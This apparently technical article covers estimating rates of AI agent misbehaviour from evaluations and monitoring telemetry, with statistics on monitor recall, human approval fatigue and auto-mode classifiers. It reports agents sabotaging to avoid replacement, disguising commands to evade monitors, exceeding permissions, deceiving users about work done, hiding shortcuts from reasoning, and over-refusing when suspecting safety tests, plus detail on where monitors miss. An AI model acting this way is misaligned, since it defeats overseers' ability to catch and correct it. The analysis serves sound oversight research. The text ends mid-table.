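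Evaluation scenarios often contain an incentive to misbehave that ordinary work lacks. Google DeepMind's researchers studied this with Gram, a tool in which one model simulates a workplace and a Gemini agent works in it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios when the simulating model was told only to observe, and in up to 8% when it provoked them. In one scenario, the agent had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the agent. The sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2% when the researchers deleted a sentence about wiping the model's weights, and fell further when they removed language describing the agent as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment".

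Both 6.2% and 0.2% apply only when the agent is in that situation. A simulation of deployment also needs an estimate of how often the situation arises. If one task in 1,000 contained such a threat, the 6.2% rate would add about 62 cases per million tasks. A modeller who applied the rate to every task would predict 62,000.

In more natural settings, researchers have found little or no sabotage. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own safety research code, where a misaligned model could have tried to weaken its safeguards. None schemed unprompted. Models that the researchers had given a hidden goal sometimes did, so the test could detect scheming. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, also found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding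 assistants on safety research.

Making an evaluation more realistic can also raise its misbehaviour score. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Gram's overall result as sabotage falling to near zero once environments were realistic and nudges few. In the paper's own tests of four models, more realistic scenarios increased concerning behaviour in three and reduced it in GPT-5.5. These scenarios were less blatant and built up more gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm embedded in routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had mostly been drastic action in response to blunt provocations, which the realistic scenarios left out. A modeller therefore cannot correct evaluation scores by assuming that they always overstate misbehaviour.

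Models also often recognise tests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own runs. It labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while working, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on awareness. Counting only the runs in which a model says it suspects a test gives a lower limit, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that such counts may be unreliable.

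Recognising a test can make an agent behave more safely or less safely. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused that gap, since the scenarios that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) suggests that an agent may take more risks if it thinks evaluators are measuring its performance, and may refuse harmless work if it thinks they are measuring safety. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the Hugging Face intrusion, GLM 5.2 decided that it was in an artificial test of capability, which led it to try out-of-scope hacks. OpenAI's own agents in the original incident had also known that they were in an evaluation. A simulation of that incident should therefore reproduce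 awareness of testing, but a simulation of agents working for customers should not use the resulting rate.

Williams and colleagues compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates measured after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Once the model was in use, they measured the same behaviours in real traffic. Across 60 comparisons, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences,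 the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

For GPT-5.4, the method was about as accurate overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly for behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half. It also covers only one reply at a time, so it cannot show how misbehaviour builds up over an agent's successive attempts. It can miss rare failures too, because a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

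## Using deployment monitoring: from alerts to a rate of misbehaviour

A large developer's agents can handle ten million cases in a few months of ordinary use, so monitoring them can reveal failures too rare to show up in tests. But monitors count alerts, and researchers have to correct that count for the monitors' errors before comparing it with a simulated rate.

### What telemetry contains and who can see it

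An agent's telemetry can include each tool call, whether a person or a rule approved it, when the user interrupted, how long the agent worked between messages, and any alert or block. How much of this anyone can reconstruct depends on who runs the software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code and from agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, so the company can follow a session from start to finish. Customers' agents send separate requests, which Anthropic has no reliable way to join into sessions.

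For customers' agents, Anthropic can therefore calculate a rate per tool call but not per task. In its sample of 998,481 tool calls, one task with 200 calls counts as much as 40 tasks with five calls each. Anthropic also cannot tell whether a financial trade an agent ordered went through, whether someone at the customer's company checked it afterwards, or whether the activity was a security test. Each customer would know these things, but only about its own agents.

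A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the sampled calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classifications. Anthropic checked some of these classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. A language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each agent's full record, including its written reasoning, and graded any misbehaviour by severity. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. Agents had disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

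The technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

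If the total was 20 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts is one per 20,000. The rate of alerts for unprompted misbehaviour is lower, because alerts from deliberate tests have to be subtracted. The tests could be more useful to a modeller, since testers know how often they tried. If, for example, 700 tests had produced 600 of the alerts, the monitor's recall on those tests would be 86%.

OpenAI's published evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that they had not. Employees report what they notice, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour that is hard to notice. OpenAI was still working on tests with models trained to obscure their reasoning.

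The monitor also read trajectories after the agents had acted, so a simulation of this system should not let an alert prevent the action that triggered it.

Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. The intrusion doesn't contradict the zero in the March figures, because those figures cover agents that employees used for coding. For the same reason, that zero isn't evidence of safety in a simulation of agents under evaluation, even though OpenAI ran both sets of agents.

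### What a count of zero can rule out

Suppose that each of *n* cases independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious event, and that the monitor never misses one. The probability of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when *np* is about 3, so the bound is

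*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the monitor has recall *r*, each case produces a recorded event with probability *pr*, and the bound becomes 3/(*nr*). The table applies this to an illustrative 20 million cases with no recorded events.

| Recall | Upper bound on the true rate | Events this would mean in 20 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 per 10 million | 3 |
| 50% | 3 per 10 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1.5 per million | 30 |
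| 1% | 1.5 per 100,000 | 300 |

The same formula gives the recall a monitor needs before finding no events can contradict a simulation. If a simulation predicts one serious event per million cases, 20 should have occurred, and finding none contradicts that prediction at the 95% level only if recall is above 3/20, or 15%. If the simulation predicts one event per 10 million, only two should have occurred, and finding none could not contradict the prediction at that level even if the monitor caught every event.

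Cases are often not independent, which makes the bound too low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.4% for each model. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repetitions of a scenario nearly always have the same result, *n* is closer to 72 and the bound is about 4%. Either bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation and suggested an attack, using a malicious software package, that he doubted any version of the system could stop.

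The bound also doesn't cover cases that the monitor never read. In the 20 million example, the 0.1% of traffic outside OpenAI's monitoring would be about 20,000 trajectories. If one in 1,000 of these went seriously wrong, there would be 20 serious events without an alert. OpenAI said that this traffic came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, which may carry a different risk from the rest.

Some gaps are much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted eleven months. These filters are meant to stop people misusing a model rather than to catch an agent exceeding its permissions, but a gap in either kind of monitoring affects a count in the same way. An absence of alerts from those chats would not have been evidence that they were harmless.

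### Recovering the true rate from flagged cases

When a monitor does raise alerts, the share of cases it flags, *q*, follows the formula from the invented example of the company with too many alerts:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

where *f* is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that the true rate is 0.1%, recall is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. In a million cases, the monitor flags 840 of the 1,000 real events and 9,990 harmless cases. It has flagged 1.083% of all cases, nearly eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

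Solving the equation for *p* recovers the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*) = (1.083% − 1%)/(84% − 1%) = 0.1%.

The result is exact only because the example gives the exact error rates. The next table keeps the flagged share at 1.083% and changes the researcher's assumptions.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.14% |
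| 42% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 84% | 0.9% | 0.22% |
| 84% | 1.1% | Below zero |

Halving the assumed recall doubles the estimated rate of misbehaviour. Changing the assumed false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point either more than doubles the estimate or gives an impossible value. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a point requires checking about 38,000 harmless cases, and the estimated rate of misbehaviour could still be anywhere from zero to 0.22%.

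Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,830 flags, they should confirm about 78, though by chance the number would usually fall between 61 and 94. Scaling that range up to all the flags and dividing by the recall gives a true rate between 0.08% and 0.12%. This estimate no longer requires the false-alarm rate, but it still depends on the recall and on reviewers recognising real events.

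OpenAI's figures on deception show how much this correction can matter. The company estimated that, in real ChatGPT traffic, about 4.8% of o3's responses and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's deceived users, for example by claiming to have done work the model had not done. That is a threefold fall. If these were raw shares of flagged responses, and the monitor had 84% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate for both models, the true rates would be 4.6% and 0.7%, a more than sixfold fall. If the false-alarm rate were 1.6%, every flag on GPT-5.2 could be false.

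A simulation of out-of-scope actions should not use either figure as its attempt rate, because a model can deceive a user about work it had permission to do and can also exceed its permissions openly.

### One classifier, several recall figures

A modeller who needs a monitor's recall will often find several figures. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier model replaces the user's approval of each action and blocks actions it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's recall on two sets of cases, and later tests provide more figures.

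| Cases | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | 83% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 89% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 93% |
| 128 ambiguous permission scenarios | 19% |

The last figure is from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an account of an outside stress test. The classifier also changed between some of the tests. Anthropic strengthened it in response to Apollo's attacks, raising the share caught from 88% to 93%. Still, differences between the scenarios probably explain much of the spread. Anthropic found that the classifier usually recognised a danger even when it let the action through. It wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission, a mistake that ambiguous scenarios make more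 likely.

The 52 real actions are the closest match to the data a simulation of oversight failure needs, but the sample is small. The classifier missed about nine of them, a recall of 83%, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The sample is also selected, because it includes an action only if an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, 83% is too high.

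Some actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check because developers can review them later. In the stress test, many risky changes got through this way. A simulation therefore needs the recall of the whole system, which is the share of dangerous actions that reach the classifier multiplied by the share of those it blocks.

On 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.4%, but false alarms accumulate over a session. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 26 such actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure if sessions typically send about 26 actions to the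 classifier. Checking a sample of the blocked actions would show roughly what share were false alarms.

### Why approval is not the same as checking

Simulations often include a person who approves or rejects an agent's actions. Telemetry records the decision but not whether the person checked the action first. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

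The 97% approval rate does not prove that users failed to read the requests, because if one request in 1,000 was dangerous, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99.9%. To measure how well people check requests, a researcher has to know which ones they should have rejected.

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and the experimenters replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

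Users in ordinary sessions reject about 3% of requests. If the two groups are comparable, a reviewer late in a session is hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a routine one, so an approval at that point is almost no evidence that the command is safe. The comparison is rough. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but the planted commands were obvious, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

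A modeller can use the fall from 17% to 5% to quantify decision fatigue. A simulation should also not assume that a person's misses are independent of a classifier's. The testers rejected 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it missed. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A simulation that assumed independence would have predicted 90.5%, overstating the benefit of the human reviewer by a factor of about two and a half.

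Many actions run without a human deciding whether to allow them. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work between one user message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But interruptions are a poor measure of how much misbehaviour users catch. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help or wanted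 to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped out-of-scope actions, but a simulation that counted every interruption as a catch would greatly overstate how much users catch.

The time between a request and the user's answer could help show whether the user checked the request before approving it. It puts an upper limit on how long the user spent reading, so an approval within a second of a long command is almost certainly not a check. A five-minute delay is much weaker evidence, because the user may have been away from the screen. Anthropic's published durations measure how long the agent works, not how long the user takes to review. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

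How well people check a model's output also depends on how much the output helps them verify it. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 alignment benchmarks and found that none measures this. In their own test of three models, the same instruction to support verification raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. A figure for reviewers' recall may therefore become inaccurate when a company changes models.

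Anthropic also compared real sessions. Among sessions flagged by its safety pipeline, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are percentages of flagged sessions, they don't show which mode had the higher rate of harm across all sessions. For example, if the pipeline had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto-mode sessions, both modes would have had the same rate of harm, about 0.06% of all sessions. Testing a simulated difference between the two modes would also require the number of unflagged sessions.

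### When the instrument changes

The error rates of auto mode's two-stage classifier show how much a change to a monitor can alter the trend in alerts. The fast first stage catches 93% of real overreaching actions, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The second stage rechecks the actions flagged by the first, which lowers recall to 83% and the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a company using only the first stage would flag 8.6% of actions. Adding the second stage would reduce that to 0.5%, a 94% fall, even though the agents had not changed.

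Changes to a product can have a similar effect. Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users on 14 August 2026, so requests for approval will have fallen sharply since then. A simulation of human approval calibrated on July data would no longer describe a typical session in September.

Changes in what the model reveals are the hardest to notice. Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning, so their recall depends on the agent mentioning what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning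 rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

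If the 26% rise in these features means that 100 shortcuts became 126, a monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have recorded 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of 10%. Someone who counted only the words would have seen a fall of 61%. Dividing each of the monitor's counts by its recall at the time (88.8%, then 63.6%) gives the actual rise from 100 to 126. Dividing both by the original recall would still show a 10% fall.

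The same problem could affect comparisons between models, including OpenAI's deception figures if its monitor relied on the models' reasoning. If false alarms were negligible, a drop in recall as large as the one in Google's run would lower a 4.8% rate to 3.4%, which is less than half of the fall to 1.6%. Recall would have had to drop by two thirds to explain the whole fall.

A company can check for drift by keeping a fixed set of known cases and running every new version of the monitor on it. This reveals changes in the monitor, but old cases cannot show that a new model has stopped mentioning its shortcuts in its reasoning. For that, the company needs evidence that does not depend on the reasoning, such as the code an agent wrote or the files it changed. The company can also run the old and new monitors on the same traffic, since any difference between their counts must come from the monitors.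 OpenAI already runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models.

### Outside checks

Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own account of its monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, and includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

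Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A modeller who takes a monitor's recall from public documents may therefore overestimate it, and should test how much the simulation's results change with lower values.

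The review could not supply a better figure because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not measure recall on the company's logs. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything. METR's review examined how much AI was speeding up AI research, so it does not provide the missing evidence on monitoring, but a study of recall would need similar access.

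Preparing data for outsiders can reveal incidents that a monitor missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found a fourth case in which its models had acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they discovered a batch that the first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed. That search had therefore found at most three quarters of the incidents.

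The later scan of 481 million transcripts had two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and in the second, Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again, but with so few cases, its recall could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Recall on unknown incidents could be even lower, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

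## Comparing the simulation with the record and judging the result

An uncertain recall figure does not prevent a researcher from comparing a simulation with a record, as long as the comparison includes the uncertainty. The procedure is the same for incident databases, evaluation logs and telemetry:

1. Choose the simulation's parameters using one set of data, then leave them alone.
2. Run the simulation many times under the conditions of a second set of data, such as its traffic and number of reviewers.
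3. Pass each run's events through the observation model to produce an artificial record.
4. See where the real record falls among the artificial ones.

### From simulated events to an artificial record

A simulation's output is more complete than any real record. Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues' guide for ecologists, *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, recommends thinning the output until it matches the sampling rate and sample size of the field data. In a simulation of oversight, the observation model does this thinning.

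If recall is uncertain, the researcher can draw a new recall value for each run. Suppose a simulation produces 600 events. With recall fixed at 83%, chance alone gives artificial records of about 480 to 516 events. If recall could be anywhere from 70% to 91%, the range widens to roughly 420 to 546. A real record of 450 events would therefore contradict the simulation if recall were fixed at 83%, but not if it could vary across the wider range.

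The method of comparison also needs testing. *The virtual ecologist approach*, by Zurell, Berger and colleagues, describes analysing artificial data as if it were real and checking the answer against the truth, which the modeller knows. *Calibration verification for stochastic agent-based disease spread models* did this for two methods of fitting an epidemic model. When the artificial data contained no new infections, one method performed poorly and the other did well. Oversight records often contain zeros, so a researcher should include artificial data with zeros in the test.

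Steps 1 and 2 need different data. Gallagher and colleagues cite an elephant model whose developers set 11 unknown parameters using one population and tested the result on other family groups. For the invented company, the researcher could calibrate on the first month and predict the second, when traffic doubled. Splitting the first month's tasks at random would give a much weaker test, because both halves would have the same traffic and reviewers, and even a model without a review queue would pass.

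### One percentage, two unknowns

Suppose a company's log shows out-of-scope actions in 2.5% of tasks. The true rate could be 5% with half of the events observed, 25% with a tenth observed, or any other combination whose product is 2.5%. Collecting more of the same data would make the 2.5% estimate more precise but would not show which combination is right.

Repeated observation can separate the number of events from the chance of detecting each one. Ecologists do this with N-mixture models, which *Counting Cats* describes as two linked processes, one for how many animals live at a site and one for the chance of counting each animal on a visit. Suppose several reviewers independently search the same 1,000 tasks. If there are 50 events and each reviewer finds half, their counts will average 25 with a variance of 12.5. If there are 250 events and each reviewer finds a tenth, the average is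 again 25, but the variance is 22.5.

Telling those variances apart would take dozens of reviews. Identifying individual events is more efficient. *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* makes the same point about searches for hidden snares. Tasks have identification numbers that allow events to be matched between reviewers, so capture-recapture may need only two reviewers. The second would find 12 or 13 of the first reviewer's 25 events if recall is 50%, but only two or three if it is 10%.

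These calculations assume that reviewers raise no false alarms and, as with overlapping databases, that their misses are independent. Repeated reviews also cannot find an action that the software never logged. The surveys in *Repeatability of wildlife surveys for estimating abundance* had a similar limit, because they could not separate an animal's chance of being detected from its chance of being available to detect.

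### Pattern-oriented modelling

Modellers can also narrow the possibilities by requiring a simulation to match several features of the record at once, which ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* gives the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. Many mechanisms could produce these, so modellers also look at how the cycles change with weather, latitude and the type of predator.

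The invented company's flat count of caught events is ambiguous in the same way, because either overloaded reviewers or a halved attempt rate could explain it. Suppose the company announces that the count did not change but doesn't give the number. The table compares the two explanations, and the second assumes that reviewers have unlimited capacity and read every alert.

| After traffic doubles | Overloaded reviewers | Halved attempt rate, unlimited review |
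|---|---|---|
| Caught events | 364, unchanged | 480, unchanged |
| Alerts | Up 100% | Up 76% |
| Share of read alerts that concern effective events | 7.3%, unchanged | Down from 7.3% to 4.1% |
| Missed events | 836 | 120 |

The rise in alerts alone would not show which explanation is correct. If the monitor's false-alarm rate had fallen from 0.5% to 0.42%, alerts would also have risen by 76% with overloaded reviewers. But the share of read alerts that concern effective events would then have risen to 8.3% instead of falling to 4.1%. Checking both patterns can therefore rule out an explanation that fits only one of them, even though each pattern is weak evidence by itself.

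The method fails if the modeller has built the pattern into the simulation. A simulation with a rule that reviewers catch 364 events a month will reproduce a flat count, but the match is no evidence about why the recorded count is flat. *Modelling Skylarks (Alauda arvensis) to Predict Impacts of Changes in Land Management* therefore counts only patterns that emerge from the interaction of the model's parts.

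A simulation also has to match all the patterns with the same parameter values. *Moving beyond abundance distributions* tested a forest model against six patterns separately and then in all 63 possible combinations, because a model can match each pattern with different values even if no single set of values matches them all. With too few patterns, many different models will pass. If the modeller uses every pattern for calibration, none is left to test the model with.

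### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation estimates a simulation's parameters when the simulation is too complicated for researchers to write a formula for the probability of its output. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version. The researcher draws parameter values from a range judged plausible beforehand, runs the simulation, and reduces its output to a few summary figures. If these are close enough to the same figures calculated from the real data, the researcher keeps the parameter values. After many runs, the kept values show which parameters fit the data.

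For the log with a recorded rate of 2.5%, this method would keep a true rate of 5% with recall of 50%, a true rate of 25% with recall of 10%, and every combination in between that also produces 2.5%. It reveals the identifiability problem but cannot solve it. If the researcher reports only the average of the kept values, that average will depend heavily on the ranges chosen at the start.

A worse failure occurs when no parameter values can reproduce the data. As Kelly and colleagues explain, the method then settles on a "pseudo-true" value, the one that comes closest. Suppose a researcher fits a model without a review queue to the invented company's two monthly counts, 364 and 364. In that model, catches must double when traffic doubles. Its closest fit is about 218 in the first month and 437 in the second, so the method settles on 218 catches per million tasks, which is wrong for both months.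 According to *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025), the uncertainty ranges are also unreliable in this situation.

The remedy is to run the fitted model again and compare its output with the data. Here, the gap between 218 and 364 is too large to be explained by chance. Some researchers first discard every region of parameter values that clearly cannot match the record. If no region remains, the model is inconsistent with the record. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) did this in four rounds before using approximate Bayesian computation on the remaining regions.

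Choosing between rival models is riskier than estimating parameters within one. *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) showed that approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) can fail to pick the true model even with unlimited data and computing power, because the summary figures may omit the information that distinguishes the models. For example, a monthly total may be enough to estimate the rate of events both in a model where agents act independently and in one where they copy each other, but it contains little information about which model is right.

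In *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, Platt (2019) found that Bayesian estimation consistently did better than methods that minimize error, but that none of the techniques could yet calibrate large models definitively.

### Simulations with language models as actors

Calibration is harder still when language models play the agents, reviewers or managers, because nobody can inspect their decision rules directly. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour that used language models as actors. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the output was believable. None included an adequate analysis of how sensitive the results were to the set-up, and most relied on a single run.

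Some modellers used real data but checked something irrelevant. Larooij and Törnberg point to simulations meant to test social media algorithms, whose developers checked whether the wording of the posts resembled real posts. Developers of an oversight simulation could make the same mistake by checking whether a simulated reviewer's comments sound like an engineer's. It would be more relevant to check whether the reviewer rejects about the same share of dangerous commands as real people do. Paid testers in Anthropic's study rejected 13.6%.

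Small changes in a prompt can also have large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Changing only the format of a player's description moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by one point in another. A modeller who tries several formats and keeps the one that matches the record has therefore calibrated the simulation, even without changing any numerical parameter.

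A match with the record also doesn't establish that the simulation works by the same mechanism as the real system. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of multiplying with two sticks marked in logarithmic scales. The sticks give the right answers, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues also found that modellers often treat evidence about individual actors as evidence about what the whole group does.

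Language models create a further problem for held-out tests, because their training data may include reports of the events they are supposed to predict. A model trained on reports of the Hugging Face intrusion could reproduce the intrusion from memorized text. Researchers can avoid this by testing on incidents that became public after the model's training data ends.

Simulations of AI oversight have one advantage over those in Larooij and Törnberg's review. The language model that plays an agent can be the same one the company deploys, so it doesn't have to imitate a human, though it still needs the deployed agent's software and instructions. Simulated human reviewers do have to imitate people, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies found that language-model actors vary less than real people. The paper's own simulation uses such actors only for strategic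 decisions, such as investment and regulation, and uses written rules for the rest. The paper makes claims about patterns rather than exact figures.

### Auditing the invented company

The most direct way to distinguish overloaded reviewers from better-behaved agents is to look for missed events. Suppose an auditor picks 1% of the second month's 2,000,000 tasks at random and checks all 20,000 without error. On average, the auditor should find about 8.4 missed events (1% of 836) if reviewers are overloaded, but 1.2 if the attempt rate has halved and reviewers read everything.

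The Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding *n* events when the expected number is *λ*, which is e^(−*λ*) × *λ*ⁿ / *n*!. Dividing the probability under overload by the probability under the halved attempt rate gives the likelihood ratio:

(8.36 / 1.2)ⁿ × e^−(8.36 − 1.2).

The probability of finding eight missed events is about 14% under overload and 0.003% under the halved attempt rate, so this result favours overload by roughly 4,300 to 1. Someone who thought the halved attempt rate was ten times as likely as overload before the audit should now think overload is about 430 times as likely as the halved attempt rate.

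The researcher can also set a threshold in advance, and treat four or more missed events as evidence of overload and three or fewer as evidence of the halved attempt rate. This rule gives the wrong answer only about 3% of the time, whichever explanation is true. The auditor should sample individual tasks rather than whole days or customers, because missed events may come in clusters.

An auditor who misses events usually produces weaker evidence. The table shows the likelihood ratio when the auditor finds the number of events expected under overload, rounded to the nearest whole number.

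| Auditor's recall | Expected under overload | Expected under halved attempt rate | Events found | Ratio in favour of overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4 | 1.2 | 8 | 4,300 to 1 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 66 to 1 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 8 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.12 | 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

The researcher has to know the auditor's recall to interpret the count. Finding four events favours overload by 66 to 1 if the auditor catches half of all events, but by only 1.8 to 1 if the auditor catches every event. The researcher could estimate recall by planting known events in the sample.

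Even the ratio of 4,300 to 1 compares only two explanations. Suppose agents behaved as before and reviewers read every alert, but the monitor's recall fell from 80% to 40%, perhaps because a new model wrote less about what it was doing. Reviewers would again catch 480 events in both months, and they would miss 720 in the second. The audit would find 7.2 of those on average, so finding eight would not distinguish this explanation from overload. The auditor could do so by checking whether the missed events had triggered alerts that nobody read. About 71% of them, or roughly six of the eight, would have done so under overload, and none would have with the weaker monitor.

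The ratio would also change if the company revealed that it had caught 364 events each month. This would rule out both explanations that assume unlimited review, because they predict 480. An alternative to overload that would fit the figure is that the attempt rate halved while reviewers kept reading 76% of alerts, as in the first month. That predicts 364 caught events and 236 missed ones, and finding eight missed events in the audit would favour overload over this alternative by about 62 to 1.

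### Four verdicts

A comparison can end in one of four ways. The examples concern the overload simulation of the invented company.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The real record lies outside the artificial ones for every recall value allowed in advance | The company catches 728 events after traffic doubles |
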